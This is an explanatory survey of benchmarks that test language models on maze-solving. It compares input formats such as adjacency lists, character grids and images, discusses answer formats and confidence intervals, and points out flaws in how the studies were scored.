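A score on 50 mazes is only an estimate of how the model would do on all mazes of that kind. Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating it from the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

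Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this interval is too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case, a model that gets 0 out of 50 has a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

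For 50 mazes, this formula gives a true accuracy of about 74% to 93% for a score of 86%, and about 22% to 48% for a score of 34%. A score of 0% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 7%. Einarsson used five mazes per size, so even five out of five is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 57%.

The gap between 86% and 34% is far too large to be noise, but many smaller gaps could be. Two scores near 50% on separate sets of 50 mazes must differ by about 20 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing both formats on the same mazes helps, because some mazes are hard in any format and the tester can compare results maze by maze. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 14 points. Miller recommends this calculation, which requires the result for every maze, not just the two averages.

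Repeating a maze adds less information than using a new one. Van Noesel's 50 runs on 3 by 3 mazes used only 14 different mazes, so a confidence interval that treats the runs as independent may be too narrow. A tester with a fixed number of questions should therefore normally use a different maze for each.

Comparing many formats can also produce apparent differences by chance. Eleven formats make 55 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, two or three pairs would appear to differ even if all eleven were equally good. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models on a large general-knowledge test and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

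### A checklist for published scores

- Is the score the share of mazes solved, or the share of a path completed before the first error?
- If the mazes have loops, does the scoring accept every shortest route?
- Could the model reason or run code before it answered, and what was the token limit?
- How did the tester count missing, cut-off and unreadable answers?
- What would a model score by guessing, or by giving the same answer every time?
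- How many different mazes did the tester use, and how wide is the 95% interval?
- If the score is part of a comparison, were the mazes, the prompt and the limits the same on both sides?

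## Adjacency lists against character grids

The gap between 86% and 34% comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues gave four commercial models the same mazes as adjacency lists and as character grids. The models were Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. When they reasoned in writing, three of them did much better with lists than with grids. The grid scores are harder to interpret because they are so uniform that the test itself may have limited them.

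### The experiment

Li and colleagues generated 50 mazes for each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9, with some loops and with the start and goal in opposite corners. They used the three prompts described earlier (a bare request, a request to reason before answering, and a request to explain after answering), each with zero, three and five solved examples. The models, sizes, formats, prompts and numbers of examples make 360 combinations, so with 50 mazes for each, the experiment required 18,000 answers.

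The researchers list path validity among their measures, but they report only exact match for this task. Validity scores would have shown how many of the answers marked wrong were open routes to the goal.

An adjacency list already contains every coordinate in the correct answer. With a character grid, the model must work out the coordinates itself, and it gets no credit if it finds the right route but miscounts a column.

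### Scores without solved examples

The table gives the percentage of mazes solved at three of the five sizes. The first number in each pair is for adjacency lists and the second is for character grids.

| Model | Prompt | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 | 9 by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Bare request | 8 / 34 | 6 / 16 | 2 / 10 |
| | Reasoning first | 86 / 34 | 80 / 16 | 42 / 14 |
| | Explanation last | 78 / 30 | 72 / 16 | 36 / 10 |
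| GPT-5-mini | Bare request | 32 / 32 | 22 / 16 | 10 / 10 |
| | Reasoning first | 30 / 32 | 24 / 16 | 8 / 12 |
| | Explanation last | 16 / 38 | 12 / 14 | 6 / 10 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Bare request | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| | Reasoning first | 78 / 26 | 60 / 8 | 24 / 14 |
| | Explanation last | 74 / 32 | 42 / 14 | 24 / 10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Bare request | 14 / 16 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 8 |
| | Reasoning first | 74 / 30 | 40 / 14 | 24 / 10 |
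| | Explanation last | 80 / 12 | 44 / 6 | 26 / 8 |

When they reasoned before answering, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek solved 74% to 86% of 5 by 5 mazes written as adjacency lists, and 26% to 34% of those written as character grids. Gemini's gap was largest at 7 by 7, where it solved five times as many mazes from lists as from grids. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, since the 95% intervals are 67% to 89% for lists and 8% to 29% for grids. The gaps shrink on larger mazes because the list scores fall. At 9 by 9, the gaps of 10 points for Claude and 14 for DeepSeek could be due to chance, although both models also did better with lists when the prompt included solved examples.

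GPT-5-mini does not fit the pattern, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. With reasoning first, its scores for the two formats were never more than 8 points apart, and with the explanation last, it did better on grids at every size. But it also correctly answered all 200 questions comparing path distances in 5 by 5 mazes, also written as lists, and its explanations gave the shortest paths, so it should be able to solve more than 30% of the mazes. Something other than finding the route probably lowered its list scores, perhaps the form of its answers or a limit on their length. The paper gives no output limit for any of the models.

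Gemini's results with the bare request are the other exception. It did better on grids than on lists at every size, and by 26 points at 5 by 5, so the advantage of lists also depends on the prompt. The models' most common error, heading straight for the goal, would succeed by luck roughly 5% of the time in these 5 by 5 mazes if the walls were independent of one another. This estimate assumes that about 27 of the 40 pairs of neighbouring cells have a passage between them and that a direct route to the opposite corner takes eight steps.

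Gemini's 8% on lists is close to that figure, but its 34% on grids is far above it, so the model must have taken at least some of the grids' walls into account. One possible reason for the gap is that a grid marks every wall, whereas in a list the model has to infer walls from missing entries. Unreadable answers could also have lowered the list score.

### What solved examples changed

Solved examples helped most when the prompt gave the least guidance. The next table shows adjacency-list scores with zero, three and five examples, averaged over the five maze sizes.

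| Model | Bare request: 0, 3, 5 | Reasoning first: 0, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6, 25, 21 | 68, 70, 66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20, 24, 24 | 21, 18, 16 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 6, 6, 6 | 52, 55, 56 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4, 32, 22 | 47, 38, 36 |

When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, adding three examples raised Gemini's score by about 19 points and DeepSeek's by about 28, which suggests that they had struggled partly because they misunderstood the task. Examples still helped much less than reasoning did. Gemini averaged 25% with three examples and no request to reason, and 68% with reasoning and no examples.

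When the models reasoned first, examples made little difference to Gemini and Claude but lowered DeepSeek's average by about 10 points. The scores only partly support Li and colleagues' claim that examples often lowered accuracy on larger mazes. On 9 by 9 mazes written as lists, with reasoning first, five examples lowered three models' scores by 2 to 8 points and raised Claude's by 6, but these differences could all be due to chance. The clearest loss was on the smallest mazes, where three examples cut DeepSeek's score from 80% to 44% when the explanation came last.

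Examples hardly affected accuracy on character grids. When the models reasoned before answering, average accuracy was between 16% and 22% for every combination of the four models and three example counts. On adjacency lists, the same combinations averaged between 16% and 70%.

### Nearly the same grid score for every model

Li and colleagues do not discuss how similar the grid scores are. The analysis below uses their published scores but is not theirs.

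On 5 by 5 grids, the two prompts that ask for reasoning or an explanation were tested with zero, three and five solved examples, and 22 of the 24 scores were between 26% and 38%. The other two, 12% and 16%, were both from DeepSeek with the explanation last, one with solved examples and one without. Some bare-request scores were also much lower, but none of the 36 scores on 5 by 5 grids was above 38%.

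The 22 scores are closer together than luck would make them. If every answer had an independent 32% chance of being right, scores on 50 mazes would have a standard deviation of √(0.32 × 0.68 / 50), or 6.6 percentage points. The actual figure is about 3. (Leaving out the two low scores after seeing them exaggerates the effect, and with all 24 scores the figure is about 6.)

The experiment used the same 50 mazes each time, so the spread would be narrow if models nearly always solved some mazes and nearly always failed the others. If 30% of the mazes had a 95% chance of success with any model and prompt, and the rest had a 5% chance, the average would be 32% and the standard deviation 3.1 points, very close to the actual figures. Random slips in counting rows and columns would not narrow the spread, because they would cause failures on different mazes in different runs.

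All four models may have succeeded on only the same third of the grids because those mazes were easy, with fairly direct routes and few forks. Alternatively, the test may have been faulty. For example, some grids may have left out part of the maze, or the stored answers may have used different coordinates from the ones the models were told to use.

Asking Gemini to reason first raised its score on 5 by 5 lists from 8% to 86% but left its score on grids at exactly 34%. This is evidence of a fault, because more reasoning should have solved a few of the remaining grids if they were merely harder. It is not conclusive, because reasoning does not help a model that has misread the grid, as happened in Bai and colleagues' test with the X. But it would be surprising if models from four companies misread the same mazes.

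### How large were the grids, and which coordinates counted?

The maze-dataset library draws a 5 by 5 maze as an 11 by 11 character grid, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues show in their paper. Li and colleagues generated their mazes with this library, but they do not give the dimensions of their grids. The only grid in their paper is 4 by 4. Without its row labels and punctuation, it reads:

```
.S.#
#...
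##.#
..#E
```

This maze has no solution because the goal (E) has walls above it and to its left. The start is not in a corner, and the grid is smaller than any in the experiment.

If each square stands for one cell, as the example suggests, this format could not represent the library's mazes. The method that Li and colleagues used makes every cell reachable, so a 5 by 5 maze would become 25 open squares, with none left for walls. The example may be only a loose illustration. But if the real grids lost information in a similar way, no model could have reliably found a stored route that the grid no longer showed, and all four models would have had the same upper limit on accuracy.

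The adjacency list in the paper's sample prompts for distance questions is also flawed. It describes the demonstration maze from the paper by Ivanitskiy and colleagues but leaves out one of its 24 passages, so no path connects the start to the goal. The printed examples are therefore a poor guide to the mazes in the experiment.

Even with a faithful drawing, a model could find the right route and still fail, because a route through a character grid can be written in several ways. These four lines all describe the same four-step route through the 3 by 3 example:

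```
cells,   (row, column):  (0,0) (1,0) (1,1) (2,1) (2,2)
cells,   (column, row):  (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2)
squares, (row, column):  (1,1) (2,1) (3,1) (3,2) (3,3) (4,3) (5,3) (5,4) (5,5)
squares, (column, row):  (1,1) (1,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,3) (3,4) (3,5) (4,5) (5,5)
```

Exact match accepts only one answer. The library writes coordinates with the row first, while the sample prompts for distance questions put the column first. Li and colleagues say that the character grids came with an explanation of the coordinate system, but they don't print that explanation or the rest of the navigation prompt.

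Confusion over notation cannot explain the scores by itself, because a model that always used the wrong notation would have scored 0%, not 32%. For example, swapping rows and columns makes every route between opposite corners wrong. A route from (0,0) must begin with a step to (0,1) or (1,0), and the swap turns each of these into the other. A route between the other two corners would start at the wrong end. The confusion could produce a score of about a third only if it affected some mazes and not others.

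The researchers also released SpatialBench, a website for viewing results and repeating the tests, but it does not settle the matter. The program behind the site, *app.py*, displays scores and writes scripts for a solver in a separate repository, and its link to the code is a placeholder. The script that publishes the site, *upload_to_hf.sh*, leaves out the results and log folders. The sample grid on the site's front page, *Evaluating Spatial World Models in Large Language Models*, is also four squares wide.

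It remains unclear how large the grids were, which coordinates the scoring program expected and whether the models were all given the same mazes. Anyone with the original prompts and stored answers could find out most of this without a language model. They could run breadth-first search on the grids as shown in the prompts, write each route in the notation the prompt asked for, and score the results. If the search also got only about a third right, the test itself would be limiting the scores. The models' errors would explain the low scores if the search got nearly everything right except mazes with several equally short routes.

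Without such a check, the grid scores are best treated as a minimum for what these models could do. They are not a limit for language models in general, because the models that solved Rodríguez Salgado's maze images typically wrote them out as text grids first.

### The conclusion that Li and colleagues draw

Li and colleagues conclude from the navigation scores and the distance questions that the models have no robust spatial world model and succeed only with particular formats and prompts. They suggest that adjacency lists suit language models better than character grids because a list gives the connections directly, while a model has to parse a grid to find them.

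The navigation scores support the claim about prompts and formats better than the claim about world models. Gemini's accuracy on the same lists rose from 8% to 86% when the prompt changed, so its success depended on the instructions. The list scores are also strong evidence that three of the models could solve small mazes when they reasoned in writing. But the claim that they lacked a format-independent map depends on their failures with character grids, and a fault in the test might have caused many of those failures.

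Even if the grids and the scoring were sound, a model that misread the walls would lack the information it needs to build a map. Its failure would show that it reads character grids badly, but not whether it forms a map when given the same maze as a list. To test whether the model forms a map, the researchers would need to confirm that it had read the grid correctly before asking for a route, for instance by asking which neighbours of a given cell were open.

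Li and colleagues' evidence is behavioural, so they suggest examining the models' internal activations next. They also note that all the mazes were flat grids and that both formats were text. Using only text keeps image recognition problems out of the comparison, but the results don't show how the models would do with pictures or three-dimensional spaces.

### Smaller models trained on one maze size

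Before turning to commercial models, Li and colleagues trained versions of T5, an older and much smaller language model from Google, to solve mazes. They trained each version on 8,000 mazes of a single size and tested it on 2,000 mazes of each size. The table shows the percentage of paths each version got right.

| Trained on | 5 by 5 | 6 by 6 | 7 by 7 | 8 by 8 | 9 by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
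| 5 by 5 | 81 | 41 | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 by 6 | 86 | 77 | 45 | 26 | 17 |
| 7 by 7 | 82 | 75 | 69 | 40 | 25 |
| 8 by 8 | 80 | 72 | 67 | 61 | 37 |
| 9 by 9 | 78 | 69 | 62 | 57 | 54 |

Training carried over to smaller mazes but not to larger ones. The version trained on 6 by 6 mazes beat the 5 by 5 version on 5 by 5 mazes, while the 5 by 5 version's accuracy halved on 6 by 6 mazes. The version trained on 9 by 9 mazes got 54% at that size, above Gemini's 42% on 9 by 9 lists. The comparison is uneven because T5 could learn from thousands of stored solutions, including any pattern in how the solver chose between tied routes.

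The drop on larger mazes could occur even if T5 had learned a general method rather than a procedure for one size. Larger mazes have longer routes, so a general method that sometimes made mistakes would score lower on them. They also contain coordinates that did not appear in training. If a model is trained on 5 by 5 mazes with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4, 11 of the 36 cells in a 6 by 6 maze have unfamiliar names. Training on 5 by 5 mazes placed at random positions within a 9 by 9 range of coordinates would make these names familiar, and any remaining drop would be due to the size of the maze.

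## Eleven input formats and three answer formats compared

Li and colleagues compared two text formats that differ in many ways at once, so their results cannot show which differences matter. Van Noesel tested two models on eleven input formats and three answer formats. Adjacency lists (lists of which cells connect) again gave the best results and character grids were again among the worst, but the stronger model sometimes did as well with cell-by-cell descriptions as with adjacency lists.

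### The experiment

Van Noesel tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which does not. The mazes were perfect and measured 3 by 3, 6 by 6 or 15 by 15, with the start in the top-left cell and the goal in the bottom-right. Each model received the mazes as adjacency lists in text and in JSON, as JSON grids, as tagged cells, as character grids and as images. All of these except the character grids came in both line-wall and occupancy versions, which makes eleven formats.

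The models had to answer with a list of coordinates, a list of directions (up, down, left and right), or a list of turns as seen by someone walking through the maze. The experiment ran every combination of model, size, input format and answer format 50 times, for a total of 9,900 runs. The prompts asked for the answer alone, so Flash-Lite could not reason in writing. The results are completion scores rather than the share of mazes solved.

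### Long lists did better than short descriptions

JSON adjacency lists gave the highest scores for both models. For Flash-Lite, text adjacency lists came second. For Pro, text adjacency lists and tagged cells came second and third, in an order that depended on the answer format and the wall encoding, and JSON grids did no better than either. Images and character grids came last for both models.

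With tagged cells, Pro can work out the neighbours in its reasoning before it chooses a route, while Flash-Lite has to do so as it writes the answer. That may be why only Flash-Lite did clearly better with both kinds of list than with every other format. The order of Pro's second- and third-best formats is less certain than the rest of the ranking, because its results with line-wall text lists and tagged cells varied a lot on the largest mazes. The 95% confidence interval extended less than 5 points either side of the average in about two-thirds of conditions, and 11.8 points at its widest.

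The JSON adjacency list, the longest format, did best, although Van Noesel had expected compact descriptions to do better than long ones. It also gave some of the highest scores relative to the number of tokens the models wrote, perhaps because they had less work before they could start searching.

The occupancy versions of the lists also lowered scores only slightly, although they contain twice as many connections. Flash-Lite scored about the same with both wall encodings, and Pro's scores began to differ only on the largest mazes. Because the score is a share of the route and occupancy routes have twice as many moves, an equal score means the model made about twice as many correct moves in a row. But half of those moves are easy, because a square between two cells has only one way onward.

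### Misplaced starts

Many of the failures with images and character grids came before any search for a route, when the model gave the wrong starting cell. Such an answer scores zero. When the models answered in coordinates on the two larger maze sizes, Pro gave the wrong starting cell for 78% of images and 55% of character grids, and Flash-Lite for 50% and 100%.

A model that began every answer with (0,0) would get exactly Flash-Lite's figures. The start is at (0,0) in every line-wall maze and at (1,1) in every occupancy maze. Half of the images and none of the character grids use the line-wall encoding, so such a model would be wrong for 50% of images and 100% of character grids. Flash-Lite may have been led to do this by the sample answer in the prompt, which begins with (0,0). If it was copying the sample, its scores of zero are weak evidence about how well it reads a layout.

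Pro's errors with images must have another cause. It misplaced the start in 78% of images overall, so even if it got every occupancy image wrong, it also misplaced the start in at least 56% of the line-wall images, where the start is in the top-left corner. Van Noesel suggests that the pictures may have contributed, because they were compressed and the lines between open cells were only one pixel wide. Those lines could have blurred or vanished when the model resized the image.

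In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reading separately by asking models for the row and column of a marked cell. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking got 27% right with maze images and 78% when the images had row and column numbers along the edges. The second score was about the same as with a text grid, so the model's main difficulty was counting rows and columns.

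Training only the part of the model that processes images, using boards from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, then raised the share of maze images the model solved in a single answer from 14% to 67%. The training included no mazes. This is stronger evidence than an error count because correcting the reading problem also improved the routes. Not all current models have this problem. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash located about 98% of the marked cells in maze images without edge labels.

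### Why turns are harder than directions

Van Noesel's third answer format consists of instructions for a walker who starts facing south, which is down on the page. "Forward" means one step ahead. "Left", "right" and "backward" mean turning that way and then taking one step. The table shows the route through the 3 by 3 example in all three answer formats.

| Move | Cell reached | Direction on the page | Walker faces before moving | Instruction |
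|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | down | south | forward |
| 2 | (1,1) | right | south | left |
| 3 | (2,1) | down | east | right |
| 4 | (2,2) | right | south | left |

Both moves to the right on the page are left turns for the walker, because someone facing south has east on their left. The first downward move is "forward" and the second is "right", because the walker is facing a different way each time.

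When a model answers in coordinates, the last item it wrote is its current position. If it answers in directions, such as "down, right, down", it has to add up the moves to find that it is at (2,1). If it answers in relative moves, such as "forward, left, right", it has to replay every turn to find both its position and its heading. A reasoning model can avoid most of this work by first writing the route in coordinates and then translating it three cells at a time (the previous, current and next cells).

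The scores fit this explanation. Both models did best with coordinates and worst with turns. Pro did about as well with directions as with coordinates, except for a slight drop on the largest mazes. With turns, it made mistakes even on 3 by 3 mazes. Flash-Lite did clearly worse with directions than with coordinates and scored close to zero with turns.

Some of the difference comes from the scoring, because only a list of coordinates gets credit for naming the start. This effect is small on long routes. Flash-Lite also repeated a word such as "right" until it reached the output limit, most often on the largest mazes, a failure that has little to do with spatial understanding.

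Van Noesel concludes that the models failed mainly when they translated a route into instructions, and less often when they searched for it. For Pro with text formats, this is reasonable because the model scored high on the same mazes when it answered in coordinates and lower when it answered in turns. The conclusion doesn't fit the results for images and character grids, where the models often misplaced the start. For Flash-Lite, the experiment can't separate the two steps, because the model had to find the route and translate it at the same time.

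### Search methods in the written reasoning

To find out how Pro approached the different formats, van Noesel searched its reasoning traces on the two larger maze sizes for words that suggested a method. "Queue", "visited" and "parent" counted as signs of a search algorithm, and "right-hand", "southeast" and "visually tracing" as signs of rules of thumb, such as following a wall or heading towards the goal. Each trace counted at most once per category.

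Algorithm words were more common with adjacency lists, and rule-of-thumb words with the other formats. For images, character grids and the occupancy versions of JSON grids and tagged cells, fewer than 20% of traces contained algorithm words. Average scores were higher for formats with more algorithm words and lower for those with more rule-of-thumb words. Unsupported claims of success, such as "I made it", also went with lower scores. JSON adjacency lists, the best format, produced algorithms and rules of thumb about equally often.

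A breadth-first search needs a list of neighbours at each step, so the format plausibly influenced the method. But the correlations compare averages for whole formats, so they don't show that Pro did better on a given format when it used an algorithm. A format that is easy to read could lead Pro both to use algorithms more often and to score higher. The method also can't explain all the differences in accuracy. Pro relied mostly on rules of thumb with tagged cells and JSON grids too, yet it scored much higher with them than with images and character grids. Van Noesel attributes that gap to misreading.

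Van Noesel developed the word list with Gemini 3 Pro from ten traces, all on 15 by 15 mazes written as text adjacency lists, and checked it on one maze in all eleven formats. A model searching a drawn grid might use different words, which the count would miss. Words such as "visited" can also appear in an ordinary description of a route. Three of the nine categories had a statistically significant correlation with the scores, which is more than chance would be likely to produce, but all the traces came from one model.

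Telling Pro to run a breadth-first search on every format would test directly whether its choice of method caused the differences in scores. If it did, scores should rise on the formats where Pro usually used rules of thumb. If Pro was misreading the mazes instead, the instruction would help much less.

### Do other studies find the same ranking?

The closest comparison is *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on perfect mazes of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells. The models reasoned before answering, and an answer counted only if it reached the goal without an illegal move. Average success was 34% with a list of the open squares' coordinates, 27% with a description in words, 15% with a character grid and 7% with an image. DeepSeek-V3 had the widest gap, solving 70% of mazes from coordinates and 5% from images.

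The coordinate list names the open squares but not the connections between them. To find a square's neighbours, the model has to work out the four adjacent coordinates and check which are on the list. The lists still gave more than twice the success rate of the character grids, so naming positions may help a great deal even without explicit connections. Jiang and colleagues did not test adjacency lists, so how much explicit connections would have added is unknown from their results.

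Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sword, Shield, and Achilles’ Heel*, more directly compared descriptions that list the connections between places with descriptions that give only coordinates, though they used rooms instead of mazes. They made 30 artificial scenes and put 57,500 queries to ten models, ranging from one with 0.6 billion parameters to ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5. The tasks included locating objects, judging whether one place could be reached from another and planning routes. Accuracy was 22 to 32 percentage points higher with connections than with coordinates, and the advantage was similar for small, medium and large models.

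When given only coordinates, the models had to infer from distances which rooms were connected. The researchers consider this enough information to navigate, but omitting the connections makes the task harder as well as changing its format. In a line-wall maze, cell coordinates alone would not be enough because they do not show the walls.

Their results on layout are less favourable to structured formats, and the best layout depended on both the model and the question. They wrote the same facts as plain prose, as a hierarchy of regions, rooms and objects, and as clusters of related places. In simple scenes, models with up to 4 billion parameters did better with the hierarchy, the largest models did better with prose, and clusters did worst at every size. In the most complex scenes, the hierarchy did best on questions about connections and reachability, while prose did best on locating objects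 and judging directions.

The same study shows how much a look-up depends on distinct names. When the researchers gave two rooms the same label, such as "Bedroom", but kept separate identification codes, the accuracy of medium-sized models fell by more than 20 points. Coordinates avoid this problem by giving every cell in a maze a different name.

*State Design Matters*, a Leiden University study by Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), is harder to reconcile with the success of JSON in van Noesel's thesis. It tested open models on tasks where the situation changes after every action. One was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.67 when sentences described the pegs and 0.27 when a JSON-like dictionary did. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored higher with the dictionary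 (0.45, up from 0.33), but none of the seven models had a statistically significant gain from it, and two did significantly worse. A table of numbers was the least reliable format, partly because some models read −1, which marked an empty space, as a disk.

Wong and colleagues conclude that plain language is the safest choice across models. They suggest that JSON mainly helps models with more training on code and structured output, although they infer this from the developers' technical reports and did not test it. What the formats contain may also explain the disagreement. A dictionary of pegs gives the disks' positions but leaves the model to work out which moves are legal, whereas a JSON adjacency list gives the legal moves from every cell. Van Noesel's JSON grids, which do not list the moves, never did better than text adjacency lists for Pro, so JSON notation alone was not enough.

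The Leiden researchers also tested maps in a task where models had to find and pick up an object in a grid world. Qwen2.5VL-7B succeeded in 24% of runs with a text description, 68% when it had to draw its own character map, and only 16% when it was given a correct map. Its poor result with the supplied map therefore doesn't show that character maps were useless to it. The researchers think drawing the map made the model reason step by step, but they say the supplied map may also have used unfamiliar symbols. Two weaker models gained little or nothing from either kind of map.

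By October 2026, some researchers were treating adjacency lists as the default. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models work with a human partner on a maze, used only adjacency lists, citing the results of the earlier Li paper. When working alone, a model had ten turns to finish a 5 by 5 perfect maze with a five-step route. GPT 5.6 Sol and Command A+ finished all 50 mazes, Qwen 3.8 27B finished 98%, and Command R, a model from 2024, finished 22%.

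The task was easier than writing out a whole route, because the models moved one step at a time and the prompt listed the legal moves at every turn. But only 53% of Command R's moves brought it closer to the goal, so a clear list of connections was not enough for a weak model.

In the shared games, the model controlled one figure and a person controlled another, and either could reach the goal. The prompt never gave the path distances. When the person's figure had the shorter route, the three stronger models gave that person the first move in 78% to 83% of games. When the routes were equally long or the model's own was shorter, they did so in at most 5% of games. These choices suggest the models could use an adjacency list to compare two routes as well as to follow one, although comparing Manhattan distances could sometimes have led to the same choice.

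## Stronger models, larger mazes and maze images

The format gap has almost disappeared in the strongest models tested since. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 98% of mazes shown as images and 99% of the same mazes written as character grids. Smaller models still have a wide gap, and even strong models fail on most mazes 30 squares wide. Tests from earlier in 2026 help explain the early failures because they separate reading the maze from searching it.

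### Solving maze images

Rodríguez Salgado's test set, MazeBench, contains 110 computer-generated pictures in the style of an old video game. Each shows a player, a treasure, walls and sometimes traps to avoid. The 100 core mazes go up to 13 by 13 squares, and the other ten are 20 by 20. Walls fill whole squares, as in the occupancy encoding, so a 13 by 13 picture is only as large as the character grid of a 6 by 6 maze with line walls.

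The model has to say whether the player can reach the treasure, give the length of the shortest path and write out the path as moves up, down, left and right. An answer counts only if all three parts are right. The table shows how many of the core mazes each model solved at different reasoning settings.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
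| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 3 | not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which always reason, solved 79 and 53.

Without reasoning, every model scored between 2% and 15%, below the 28% that always answering "unreachable" would score. The models tended to answer that a route existed when there was none. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did this on 25 of the 28 core mazes that have no route.

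Rodríguez Salgado argues that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 read the pictures well, and that without reasoning they fail because they cannot plan. The evidence is that both models solved all eight of the simplest mazes, which have few or no walls and a straight route. Of 15 mazes in which walls fill a quarter of the squares, GPT-5.4 solved one and GPT-5.5 solved two. But solving a nearly empty maze only shows that a model can find the player and the treasure, not that it can find the walls.

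The scores with reasoning are better evidence. At the low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 13 of those 15 mazes and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, so the models must have got nearly all the information they needed from the pictures. They may still have needed the reasoning to turn that information into a usable map, as well as to search the map.

### The same mazes as character grids

To find out why the Claude models did so badly, Rodríguez Salgado replaced each picture with a correct character grid of the same maze. The grids use S for the start, G for the goal, a full stop for an open square, # for a wall and T for a trap. Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 6% to 80%, and Opus 4.7's from 31% to 90%.

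Opus 4.7 used low reasoning effort both times, so only the format changed. Sonnet scored 6% without reasoning and 80% with low effort, so both the format and the effort changed. At low effort, Sonnet solved 2% of the images, so the gap between formats at the same effort is 78 percentage points, larger than the 74-point gap between the original scores.

A model that is given a correct grid no longer has to read the maze from a picture, but it still has to find the route. Opus 4.7 gained 59 points with the grid, so most of its failures with images must have come from misreading them. Assuming it could solve a maze only after reading the picture correctly, and then succeeded 90% of the time, its 31% score with images means it read roughly a third of them correctly (31 divided by 90). The same calculation for Sonnet gives about one picture in 40.

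Some of these reading errors appear in the written reasoning, where Opus 4.6 described an empty 5 by 5 maze as 7 by 7, an 8 by 8 maze as 10 by 10 and a 9 by 9 maze as 11 by 11. In the 9 by 9 maze, where the treasure was unreachable, it then gave a 14-step route that went through walls, though its search of the misread maze may have been sound.

Miscounting rows and columns is a plausible cause, and it was the main difficulty for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When Zhang and colleagues numbered the rows and columns of their maze images, the share of mazes that model solved in a single answer rose from 14% to 39%.

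The Claude results also suggest that language models can solve mazes written as character grids. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, no model solved more than 38% of 5 by 5 mazes in this format. Sonnet 4.6 solved 80% and Opus 4.7 solved 90% of a set that includes grids of 13 by 13 squares, slightly larger than the 11 by 11 squares that a 5 by 5 line-wall maze takes up. Both models did well on the mazes that have a route. Even if they got all 28 mazes without a route right, Opus must have solved at least 62 of the other 72 (86%), and Sonnet at least 52 (72%).

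It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models, because the tests also differ. MazeBench accepts up to 50 shortest paths for each maze instead of one, and it requires moves instead of coordinates, so a model can start its answer without working out where the player is on a numbered grid. Some of its mazes are also nearly empty. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model tested in both experiments, and Rodríguez Salgado tested it only on images. The result therefore shows that language models can read and search character grids, but it doesn't show that the four models Li and colleagues tested could have done so.

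### Telling a model not to write a grid

Models may solve maze images by converting them into text, and a prompt that forbids this might show whether they need to. Rodríguez Salgado told two models to trace the path by eye, as a person would, and not to convert the maze into a grid or run a search in writing. GPT-5.4 at low effort solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 of the same 20 with the standard prompt.

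A difference of two mazes could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's reasoning is hidden, so we can't tell whether it followed the instruction. Sonnet 4.6, whose reasoning is visible, wrote out a grid anyway, so the experiment failed to produce the condition it was meant to test. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that Sonnet used a forbidden method because it had no other, but it may have had another and defaulted to its usual one. Neither explanation settles whether this kind of search counts as spatial understanding.

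### Mazes of 20 by 20 squares

GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved four of the ten largest MazeBench mazes: three that have no route and one with a 37-step route. It ran out of tokens on two others and wrongly declared the goal unreachable in another, which has a 41-step route. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that the model searches step by step and fails when the search no longer fits in the token limit.

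The token limit directly explains only two of the six failures. In three of the others, GPT-5.5 gave the correct length of the shortest path (28, 30 and 42 steps) but a path that was not on the stored list. It is unlikely to have got all three lengths right by luck. The model may have found a shortest path and then made a mistake when writing it down, or it may have given a correct path that was missing from the list. If all three paths were correct, the score would be seven out of ten. Replaying the model's moves on the mazes would show whether they were.

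### Mazes of 30 by 30 squares

Maze-Hard, the set that several groups use to train small networks, is harder still. Its mazes are 30 by 30 squares, and the shortest path through each has at least 110 steps. Walls fill whole squares, so the mazes are about as large as van Noesel's 15 by 15 mazes, which take up 31 by 31 squares. But Maze-Hard's mazes have loops, and some have millions of equally short routes.

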